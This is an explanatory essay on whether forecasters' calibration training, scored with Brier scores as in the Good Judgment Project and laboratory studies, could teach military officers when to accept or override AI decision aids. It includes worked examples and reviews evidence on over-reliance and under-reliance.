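# Using forecasters' calibration training to teach people when to rely on AI advice

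## What calibration is, and how it might apply to AI advice

Suppose a staff officer in a military headquarters uses a large language model to read incoming reports and recommend what to do. The model predicts that the enemy will cross at the northern bridge and recommends moving the reserve north. The officer has read some of the same reports and thinks the southern bridge is more likely. The officer has no time to go through everything the model has processed, and nobody will know for hours which prediction was right. The model is an AI aid, a system that gives a person a recommendation they can accept or override. The officer's choice to accept or override it is a reliance decision.

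Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the US Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that stress, fatigue and information overload lead soldiers to accept AI output without questioning it, especially when it sounds confident. He wants the Army to build AI into its combat training centers and wargames, mainly to find out how soldiers use it under stress, but he does not propose scoring each officer's decisions.

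Weather forecasters, entrants in forecasting tournaments and some intelligence analysts have trained themselves in calibration, which means stating probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen. They learned through instruction, scored feedback, or both. To apply the same method to AI advice, trainers would record many of an officer's decisions about whether to rely on an AI aid, score them against known answers that neither the officer nor the aid can influence, and show the officer the pattern. She might override the aid too readily on questions about terrain, for example, or accept nearly everything late in a long shift. Hardly anyone has tested this directly. There is a good deal of evidence about forecasts and some from short experiments on AI advice, but what either implies for commanders and staffs is mostly inference.

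### Scoring ten forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated person calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, describe discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, as how well a forecaster separates events that occur from events that do not. For someone working with an AI aid, discrimination is the ability to tell when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

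The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. Brier, working at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), with an example of ten daily forecasts in which rain fell on three days. The table uses the same rainfall and adds three invented forecasters.

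| Day | Rain | Ames | Squared gap | Boyd | Squared gap | Cole | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 6 | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
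| 8 | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | yes | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 10 | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.21 | | 0.20 | | 0.12 |

Ames is perfectly calibrated because he forecast a 30% chance of rain on ten days and it rained on three of them. But his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to stay indoors, because he always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. Brier showed that a forecaster who gives the same number every day scores best by giving the base rate, and he warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

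Boyd discriminates well, since it never rained on a day when he ruled rain out. But it rained on only three of the five days when he was certain it would, and this overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of sorting the days, so he barely beats Ames. Cole sorts the days exactly as Boyd does but says 60% where Boyd says 100%. Boyd could get Cole's score just by looking at his own record, without learning any more meteorology. Calibration training aims for this kind of improvement. Brier saw something similar in a real series of 85 rain forecasts. Forecast and observed probabilities were related, but he concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale.

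Mandel and Barnes give the standard way to split the score into parts:

$$B = VI - DI + CI$$

$VI$ is the variance of the outcomes. It depends only on the base rate, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three forecasters. $DI$ measures discrimination. It rained on 60% of the days that Boyd and Cole marked as wet and on none of the others. Both figures are 0.3 from the base rate, so Boyd and Cole each have a $DI$ of 0.3² = 0.09. Ames has a $DI$ of zero. $CI$ measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Half of Boyd's forecasts are off by 0.4, which gives a $CI$ of 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, while Ames and Cole have a $CI$ of zero. Boyd's total is 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.20, as in the table.

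The variance term matters a lot for AI advice. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that a good Brier score is much easier to get by forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it varies little, than in St. Louis. It is similarly easy to get a good score by forecasting whether an accurate AI aid will be right, because it usually is. If the aid is right 95% of the time, an officer who says "95%" about every recommendation scores 0.0475, which looks excellent, without being able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

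Brier also wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ and states $q$. The score she should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. So she does best by reporting what she believes. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, and a training programme needs one if the trainees' stated probabilities are to mean anything.

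Published Brier scores can't always be compared directly, because they follow two conventions. Brier added the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", which doubles every value, so a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 in his paper and 0.21 here. People still confuse the two. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) writes out a two-term sum for a forecaster who gave 60% to an event that happened, but prints the result as 0.16 instead of 0.32.

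### Three judgments in one decision

A forecaster only has to judge how likely something is. The officer with the two bridges has to judge how likely their own answer is to be right, how likely the aid's answer is to be right, and which to follow, given the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Suppose the enemy must use one of the two bridges. The officer is 70% sure it will be the southern one, but the aid, which is right on 90% of questions like this, recommends the northern one, so exactly one of them is right. If they don't tend to fail on the same cases, the chance that the aid is right and the officer wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Given that they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

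If a wrong acceptance does harm $C_a$ and a wrong override does harm $C_o$, the officer should accept when the aid's chance of being right is above $C_a/(C_a + C_o)$. If a wrong acceptance is four times as harmful, perhaps because the reserve could not get back south in time, the threshold is 80%. The aid's chance is just below that, so the officer should override. But suppose that when this officer has said "70%" in the past, she has been right only 60% of the time. Using 0.6 instead raises the aid's chance to about 86%, so she should accept. Her overconfidence alone would have led her to the wrong choice.

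No one will do this calculation in a command post, but people seem to weigh something like its inputs. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that reliance depends on both a person's self-confidence and the AI's stated confidence, and that either can mislead. In their first study, 94 online participants read 20 short profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the answer of a simple statistical model, and then made a final decision. Participants whose confidence was further from their accuracy more often stuck with a wrong answer when the model was right (a correlation of 0.40) and more often ended up wrong when the model was wrong (0.34). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who is bad at guessing incomes would tend to do poorly on all three measures.

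Their last study is more informative because they intervened to calibrate people's self-confidence. Participants then rejected correct advice less often, but they did not accept wrong advice any less often. One plausible reason is that an overconfident person who discovers how often she is wrong will defer to the AI more often, including when it is wrong. Hay worries about soldiers who accept AI output unchecked, and the intervention did not reduce that kind of error.

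Forecasters' training has dealt with the accuracy of their own judgments. Mellers and colleagues describe the module used by the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a series of forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. The module trained forecasters to look at how often similar events had happened and only then consider the details of the case, to imagine possible futures, to use decision trees, and to watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. The closest it came to covering someone else's accuracy was a tip to average the available estimates from polls, models and experts. Averaging is sensible when you cannot tell which source is better, but it does not teach you to tell, and an officer who has to choose between two bridges cannot average them.

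An estimate of how likely the aid is to be right on a given case is itself a forecast, though, and trainers could score it the same way as in the table. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants did a version of this task: they judged whether an AI's answer was correct and learned immediately whether they were right. According to the paper, such learning requires people to add up their prediction errors over many encounters, work out how the AI's stated confidence relates to its real accuracy, and then change how much they rely on it.

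Forecasters' training does not teach people to weigh the consequences of different errors. Tetlock and Mellers concede that the Brier score penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally, whereas in practice missing a big event is usually worse than a false alarm. In a headquarters, the consequences for the officer may also differ from those for the mission. Hay observes that a commander who trusts his own judgment and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available.

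These judgments can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting AI advice more often than would give the best expected result, and under-reliance is accepting it less often than that. Experimenters such as Ma and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations after which the person's final answer was also wrong, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations after which the person's final answer was still wrong.

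Both terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in this field and cautions that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system can perform well while merely complying with it. This is the same problem as in the Ames example, but with an AI aid instead of the weather. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, so these results may not apply to trained officers.

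### What the analogy needs

Whether people learn from experience depends a good deal on the feedback they get. In a kind learning environment, feedback is quick, accurate and representative of later work. Robin Hogarth, in a passage that Didau quotes, gives the example of the meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained. In a wicked learning environment, feedback is late, missing, distorted or unrepresentative. Hogarth's example is the emergency-room physician, who must decide fast and typically sees only how the patient responds in the short term.

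To put the officer in the meteorologist's position, an exercise would have to offer many cases, known outcomes, prompt feedback and realistic error rates.

The number of cases matters because small records mostly reflect chance. An officer who says "80%" but is really right six times in ten will still get eight or more out of ten about one time in six, and might reasonably conclude that her "80%" is sound. She would almost never get eighty or more out of a hundred. She learns most about when to accept or override the aid from cases where her answer differs from the aid's. If they differ on a quarter of questions, two hundred questions yield fifty such cases, and fewer for each topic or level of confidence.

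There is some direct evidence on the role of known outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered a series of questions with a language-model assistant without learning after each one who had been right. By the final question, how much the assistant persuaded them no longer depended on its track record. Earlier experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung had found that people could gauge the quality of advice without explicit feedback. The newer paper suggests that a numerical estimate, such as the year of a historical event, lets people check an adviser against their own memory. A yes-or-no answer gives them less to check, and a fluent model can argue well for a poor answer. A recommended course of action written in confident prose looks closer to the yes-or-no case, though none of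 these experiments involved planning an operation.

Some outcomes become known too late to teach anyone much. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper about senior managers, proposes that when results take a long time, people may have to check the assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the meantime. This gives trainees earlier feedback on their reasoning, but doesn't tell them whether they were right.

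The aid should make errors about as often in training as it does in use. Ma and colleagues chose their 20 cases so that the model's accuracy matched the confidence it displayed. It was right on six of the ten low-confidence cases and nine of the ten high-confidence cases. A trainee who practises with an aid that fails one time in four will learn to expect that error rate. If the deployed version fails one time in fifty, she may override it far too often. Even an accurate lesson may be out of date if the developer replaces the model after training.

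## Weather forecasters, bridge players and early laboratory training

Psychologists have long used weather forecasters as the standard example of good calibration. Forecasters get many similar cases, prompt answers and an honest record of their errors. In 1965 the US weather service began a nationwide programme of giving the public a probability of rain (Murphy and Winkler, *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*, 1984). It could score each forecast the next day using Brier's score or a similar measure. Murphy and Winkler (*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, 1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably, "reliability" being the meteorologists' word for calibration.

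Most professions are less well calibrated than weather forecasters. Stone and Opel (2000) argue in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that medical and clinical psychology programmes teach students the signs of an illness but rarely how to turn those signs into a probability, whereas meteorology programmes teach both the signs of coming weather and how to turn them into a probability.

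Forecasters' good record may also partly reflect good advice. By 1984 the weather service was using statistical procedures to produce probabilities for many variables, and a forecaster who sees a well-calibrated probability before stating her own may be better calibrated as a result. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments, one of which, run in four forecast offices, tested how guidance forecasts affected the rain probabilities that forecasters gave. These forecasters were in much the same position as an officer with an AI aid.

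Bridge players are the other well-known example. Two pairs of players bid for the right to choose trumps, and the winning bid, called the contract, commits one pair to taking a minimum number of the 13 tricks. A few minutes later everyone at the table knows whether that pair succeeded. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren had players estimate the probability that the contract would succeed. Expert players were very well calibrated, and amateurs less so. Keren attributed this to the experts having repeatedly made the same kind of judgment about similar cases. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) list Keren's players, meteorologists and racetrack bettors as exceptions to the general finding that people are poorly calibrated, and note that all three groups get timely feedback.

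But amateurs also find out within minutes whether the contract succeeded, so prompt feedback can't explain why the experts are better calibrated. The experts have played far more hands. They may also have paid closer attention to their results, or become experts because they were already good at judging hands. The same problem applies to the weather forecasters, who chose meteorology, studied it for years and kept their jobs. Comparing people who differ in all these ways can't show how much of their calibration came from feedback.

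There is a theoretical reason to think that knowing the outcomes helps calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a person with consistent beliefs should expect her own record to be well calibrated if she learns the outcome of each judgment before making the next. Without that feedback, she should expect good calibration on a set of similar events only if she thinks the events are independent of one another.

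Suppose an analyst has ten reports from one informant. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he is honest, in which case all ten are true, and a 20% chance that he invented them all. She is right to give each report 80%, but either all ten will turn out true or none will, so her record can't show eight out of ten. If she learns whether the first report is true before judging the second, she can move to nearly 100% or nearly 0% for the rest. Similarly, an AI aid that has misread a map could make ten recommendations that all go wrong in the same way. Kadane and Lichtenstein thought that efforts to train people in calibration might be misplaced.

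### Most of the gain came after one session

Unlike a weather service or a bridge club, a laboratory can test whether people with no special experience become better calibrated after a few hours of feedback. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people complete 11 sessions of 200 judgments each, on general knowledge questions with two possible answers. According to Stone and Opel, participants received a graph after each session showing how often they had been right at each level of confidence, along with their Brier score and measures of calibration and overconfidence. They then discussed the results with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

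Calibration improved considerably, almost all of it right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions found the same pattern. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made 2,200 judgments, which would take a weather forecaster six years at one forecast a day, but they got most of the benefit from the first 200 and a short conversation. They probably learned that their "90%" was too high and started saying something lower, which is the correction that would turn Boyd's forecasts into Cole's. It seems unlikely that they learned to think differently about general knowledge in that time.

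The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Training officers on quiz questions may therefore do little to prepare them to work with an AI aid.

The effect seems to last at least some months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested their trainees three months to a year later with 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. They compared 15 trainees with 12 untrained people and with 8 researchers and assistants, themselves included, who knew the literature on overconfidence. The untrained group's average confidence was 5.7 percentage points above the share of questions they got right, while the trainees' was 2.9 points below. Untrained people said they were certain of 22% of their answers, and 85% of those were right. The trainees said they were certain of just under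 10%, and 96% of those were right.

The researchers were underconfident by 6.8 points, and their overall calibration was no better than the untrained group's. Knowing that people tend to be overconfident had apparently made them too cautious, and they had no record of their own calibration to use in judging how far to adjust.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were cautious about crediting the training. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because their confidence changes less than their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured this by dividing the difference in average confidence between easy and hard questions by the difference in accuracy. A person whose confidence changed as much as their accuracy would score 1. The untrained group scored 0.37, the researchers 0.60 and the trainees 0.30, which was not significantly different from the untrained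 group. Training had lowered the trainees' overall confidence without making them better at noticing when a question was hard.

So the trainees may have looked well calibrated partly because the new test was about as hard as the old one, with about two-thirds of the questions answered correctly on both. Suppose a trainee is perfectly calibrated at that level, and then her accuracy drops by 10 points on harder questions. With a score of 0.30, her confidence drops by only 3 points, so she is overconfident by 7. An officer trained in a quiet classroom could become overconfident in the same way in a headquarters where the reports are worse and she hasn't slept.

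### What each kind of feedback changes

Outcome feedback shows a person whether each judgment was right, while calibration feedback shows how their stated probabilities compare with what happened across many judgments. Trainers can also teach the subject itself, for instance by telling a doctor that a high fever often goes with pneumonia. Stone and Opel call this environmental feedback, although it is closer to ordinary teaching.

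Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared several kinds of feedback using forecasts of football games. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to give probabilities that were too high. As in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the gain came in a single step, but here it came between the second and third sessions, when participants had received feedback twice. A record of 55 forecasts is noisy, so one round may not have been enough to convince people. Another group received feedback on their discrimination, or how well they separated wins from losses. Such feedback doesn't show people what to look for in a team, and Stone and Opel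 report that this group did not improve on any measure.

Stone and Opel then tested calibration feedback and teaching the subject itself on the same task. They showed 100 slides of artworks, half hard to date and half easy, to 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Then 29 students received a graph of their calibration and two to five minutes of advice, mostly to avoid extreme probabilities when they weren't warranted. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the four periods and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. All 84 then judged 100 new slides.

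| Measure | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 to 10.6 | 17.6 to 18.4 | 18.8 to 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 to −2.2 | 4.1 to 11.2 | 4.9 to 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 to 0.039 | 0.054 to 0.092 | 0.055 to 0.056 |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 to 0.259 | 0.287 to 0.233 | 0.286 to 0.273 |

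Each cell gives the average before and after training, and higher discrimination is better. Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination but did not reduce overconfidence, and increased it on the easy slides. Stone and Opel concluded that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training.

The calibration result is weaker than it appears in the table. On the hard slides, overconfidence fell only just significantly more than in the untrained group, and on the easy slides the difference was not significant. The trained students became less overconfident simply by rarely saying 0% or 100% and giving mostly probabilities between 30% and 70%, which left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides. On the hard slides, only the lecture group's Brier scores clearly improved more than those of the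 untrained students.

The lecture group had reason to grow more confident, since their accuracy on the hard slides rose from 57% to 71%. But the lecture presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules, and nobody told the students how often the rules would be wrong, so they overestimated how much they had learned.

None of these experiments tested AI advice. If their results hold for it, showing an officer her own record would help her state her confidence more accurately but not spot a bad recommendation. For that, she would need to learn about the aid, such as which kinds of reports it tends to misread. If a trainer briefed her on the aid's weaknesses without any scored practice, she might become too sure that she could catch its mistakes.

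The evidence on outcome feedback is more mixed than Benson and Önkal's result implies. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In a study by Stankov and Crawford, learning the answers on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback works when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. Five surprising failures do this, but a long series of right and wrong answers may not, because people have to keep count themselves. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which outcome feedback improved calibration, and one in which adding a performance summary did not improve it further.

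### Training outside the laboratory

Unlike general knowledge questions and art slides, real forecasts have answers that nobody knows yet. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested training in a tournament where 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The training took less than 30 minutes and needed no instructor. Its more challenging version modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores.

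Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found signs that generic training can carry over to a different subject, which is more encouraging than the patchy transfer in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments. But they relied on matching, which compares people who are alike on recorded characteristics and can't account for unrecorded ones, such as how hard a student tried. They call the study a proof of concept because the effect was modest.

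A course like this is unlikely to make people as well calibrated as a weather forecaster, who has spent years on one kind of event and knows a great deal about it. The course quickly gets people to adjust the numbers they give, usually downwards. Only the course is a training programme in the ordinary sense. The experiments give trainers some reason to expect it to reduce an officer's overconfidence in her own answers, but no reason to expect it to teach her when the aid is wrong.

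Trainers could instead reproduce the forecaster's experience by having officers make reliance decisions and learn the answers for as long as it takes. No one knows how long that would be, because nobody has randomly assigned people to become meteorologists or bridge experts. Giving officers enough practice could also be hard. An officer who made 40 scored decisions in each exercise would need five exercises to match the number in just one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions.

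## The Good Judgment Project's one-hour training

Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored four yearly tournaments to find better ways of forecasting. Five university teams entered, each with its own forecasters. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events for months at a time and saw their scores as they went. After two years, the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. As an experiment, the project chose at random which of its forecasters took a short course before they started.

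*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the volunteers from the project's first two years. The project recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. Regardless of their accuracy, they earned $150 or $250 a year if they answered enough questions. Most spent several hours a week on the questions.

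Each year, forecasters chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, or whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Each question had a deadline and a clear test of what counted as a yes. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA left out events it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers whenever they liked.

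A forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it or the question closed, and the score for the question was the average of the daily Brier scores. The project used Brier's two-term version, so its scale is double the one used for Ames, Boyd and Cole. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance for 60 days and 75% for the next 40, and then it happens. She scores 1.125 a day for the first 60 days and 0.125 a day after that, an average of 0.725. If she had switched to 75% after 30 days, she would have averaged 0.425. Forecasters could see their average score and their rank on a leaderboard, which the project updated each time a question closed.

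### What the course taught

The course never took more than an hour, but its content changed. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the changes. In the first year, the project tried two versions, one on probability and one on imagining scenarios, which resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received. The project merged them in the second year. In the third, it revised the advice after watching its best forecasters, added a part on politics, and called the result CHAMPS KNOW, with a letter for each piece of advice.

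| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Use comparison classes: ask how often events of this kind happen |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust and update the forecast when appropriate |
| M | Use mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Carry out a post-mortem on past forecasts |
| S | Select the right questions to answer (in the fourth year, the right amount of effort for each) |
| K | Know the power players and what they want |
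| N | Consider the norms and protocols of institutions |
| O | Let other perspectives inform the forecast |
| W | Allow for wildcards, such as accidents and shocks |

A question from the first year shows how the first and third of these work together. On 1 September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and then lowered the figure as time passed without one.

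The size of that adjustment follows from the base rate. If the chance of four quiet months is 0.8, and a clash is equally likely at any time, the chance of one quiet month is $0.8^{1/4}$, or about 0.95. So a forecaster with no other news should lower the forecast to about 11% at the start of November and 5% at the start of December.

On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams of trained forecasters averaged 1.44 on the question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored. Untrained people working alone averaged 1.31, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 19%. The trained forecasters probably did worse because they followed the advice and lowered their estimates, but one question isn't enough to judge whether that advice was good.

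Choosing the comparison class takes judgment too. Chang and colleagues apply comparison classes to the 2002 American intelligence estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They count 26 of 194 countries with such weapons (13%), and 3 of 18 in the Middle East (17%). Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so an analyst had good reason to estimate a probability well above 17%. But Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered a base rate, and policymakers treated the estimate as certain.

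In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick the pieces of advice they had used. Forecasts explained with comparison classes were the most accurate, but forecasters ticked that box on only 580 explanations, compared with 2,992 for hunting for information. The political advice showed no benefit. Forecasts explained with post-mortems were the least accurate, probably because people mostly do post-mortems after getting something wrong. Since forecasters chose what to tick, these figures can't show which advice caused the improvement, and Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the rest of the course was useless. People still use the course, including one student in Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge* who describes relying mainly on CHAMPS KNOW.

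### How much it helped

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions in the year.

| Year | Untrained | Score | Trained | Score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability course) | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 (scenario course) | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
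| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. The difference was statistically significant in all four years. A person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. In the first year, untrained forecasters did roughly 0.08 better than that, and the courses improved scores by another 0.04, which is a good result for an hour of training.

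The two largest gains came before the full version of CHAMPS KNOW existed. Gains may have been smaller with the longer course because the questions and many of the forecasters had changed, but nothing suggests that the added political material helped.

Leaving out people who answered few questions could have distorted the comparison. If the course discouraged weaker forecasters from continuing, the remaining trained forecasters would look better than the untrained group even if the training hadn't improved anyone's forecasts. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their analysis of the first year and still found that training helped.

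They also found that the training improved both calibration and discrimination. In Stone and Opel's experiment with art slides, a calibration graph improved only calibration. The difference may be that the project's course taught people how to arrive at a number as well as warning them about overconfidence. A later analysis, which the researchers describe in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, points to another explanation. They found that training reduced noise, the random scatter in people's forecasts, without reducing bias or giving people more information. Less scatter would improve both calibration and discrimination.

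Practice and cognitive ability made largely separate contributions to accuracy. People who scored higher on tests of numeracy, reflection and spatial reasoning forecast better in all four years. After the first year there was no sign that training helped them more or less than others, so trainers would have little reason to reserve such a course for the cleverest officers. Training, practice, ability and the measures of motivation together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

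Chang and colleagues use "practice" to mean the number of forecasts a person made on each question. Someone who returns to a question five times has more recent information than someone who answers once, so frequent updaters' better scores don't show that they learned from repetition. Some of the benefit of training also seems to have come through updating, since trained people made 4.27 forecasts per question in the third year and untrained people made 1.90. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped in the first two years after they allowed for updating. Even so, an officer who has to accept or override a recommendation within minutes would not get whatever part of the gain came from updating.

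### Confidence, alone and in teams

Moore and colleagues looked at how sure forecasters were of the outcome they thought most likely, using 494,552 forecasts from the first three years. On average, people were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points, though the paper's abstract gives 3%. In a review of earlier studies, mostly done in laboratories, the usual figure was 9 points.

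| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by about half among people working alone, mostly by making them less sure. Trained teams were overconfident by less than one point, but the difference from untrained teams was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues saw no sign that training's effect wore off during the forecasting year, which lasted about nine months. However, forecasters could reopen the course at any time, so they did not have to rely on memory.

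People still made serious mistakes when they were most confident. When they said they were 100% certain, they were right only 84% of the time, less often than when they said 95%. The worst of these forecasts came soon after a question opened, when there was the most time for something to change.

Teams improved accuracy more than training did. They had up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second, and they shared news and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. According to Mellers and colleagues, in the middle two weeks of the first year's questions, untrained people scored 0.40 alone and 0.33 in teams, while people who had taken the probability course scored 0.36 alone and 0.30 in teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the overall benefit of training and of more engaging ways of working, such as teams, at about 10% each. The project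 also taught its teams how to argue well, so some of their advantage may have come from that instruction.

Moore and colleagues suspect that their teams did well because the members were strangers who never had to get along, impress each other or do anything together except forecast. On a headquarters staff, a captain who doubts a recommendation that her colonel has just endorsed has more to lose by saying so than those forecasters did.

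### Both groups saw their scores

The untrained forecasters also received feedback. Chang and colleagues state that forecasters could view their score and their rank within their condition, and Moore and colleagues confirm that everyone received frequent feedback. So the experiment compared feedback alone with feedback plus a course. It had no group, trained or untrained, that forecast without feedback.

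The 6 to 12% gain is therefore what the course added for people who were already getting feedback. We can't tell from it how much the feedback helped, or whether the course would have worked without it. Moore and colleagues think the regular scores may have helped people retain the lessons, but they couldn't test this. The tournaments therefore don't prove that scoring officers' reliance decisions would improve those decisions, because the measured gain came from the course.

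Besides instruction, the course included a short test in which people rated their confidence in their answers and then learned how accurate they had been. This test may account for some of the apparent effect of the course's advice, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved after a single round of feedback, though that round covered 200 questions.

The limited indirect evidence suggests that the scores taught people little by themselves. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had spent a year in the tournament scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year the veterans did worse than the newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33, although some of the newcomers came from rival teams, where they may have had practice. Moore and colleagues likewise found that people with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than people with one. They contradict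 themselves on whether calibration improved within a year, reporting an improvement in the results section but no evidence of one in the limitations section.

Untrained people working alone were still much less overconfident than people in most earlier studies. These forecasters were well calibrated from the start, before they had seen many scores, so feedback may not be the reason. The website may have helped by making them give a probability to every possible outcome, which other research has found to reduce overconfidence.

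The feedback was also hard to learn from. A forecaster who sees an average score of 0.38 can't tell whether she is overconfident, bad at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or unlucky in her choice of questions. The score also depends on forecasts she may have made months earlier. Officers could get calibration graphs like those in the laboratory experiments within an hour of an exercise, so the veterans' lack of progress is only weak evidence against scoring officers' decisions about when to rely on AI advice.

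To measure the effect of scoring, trainers would need some officers to make the same decisions with the same AI aid but never see their results. They would also need to give the course to half of the officers in each group. Without the group that sees no results, they would repeat the tournaments' design and learn only whether the course helped.

### Volunteers and staff officers

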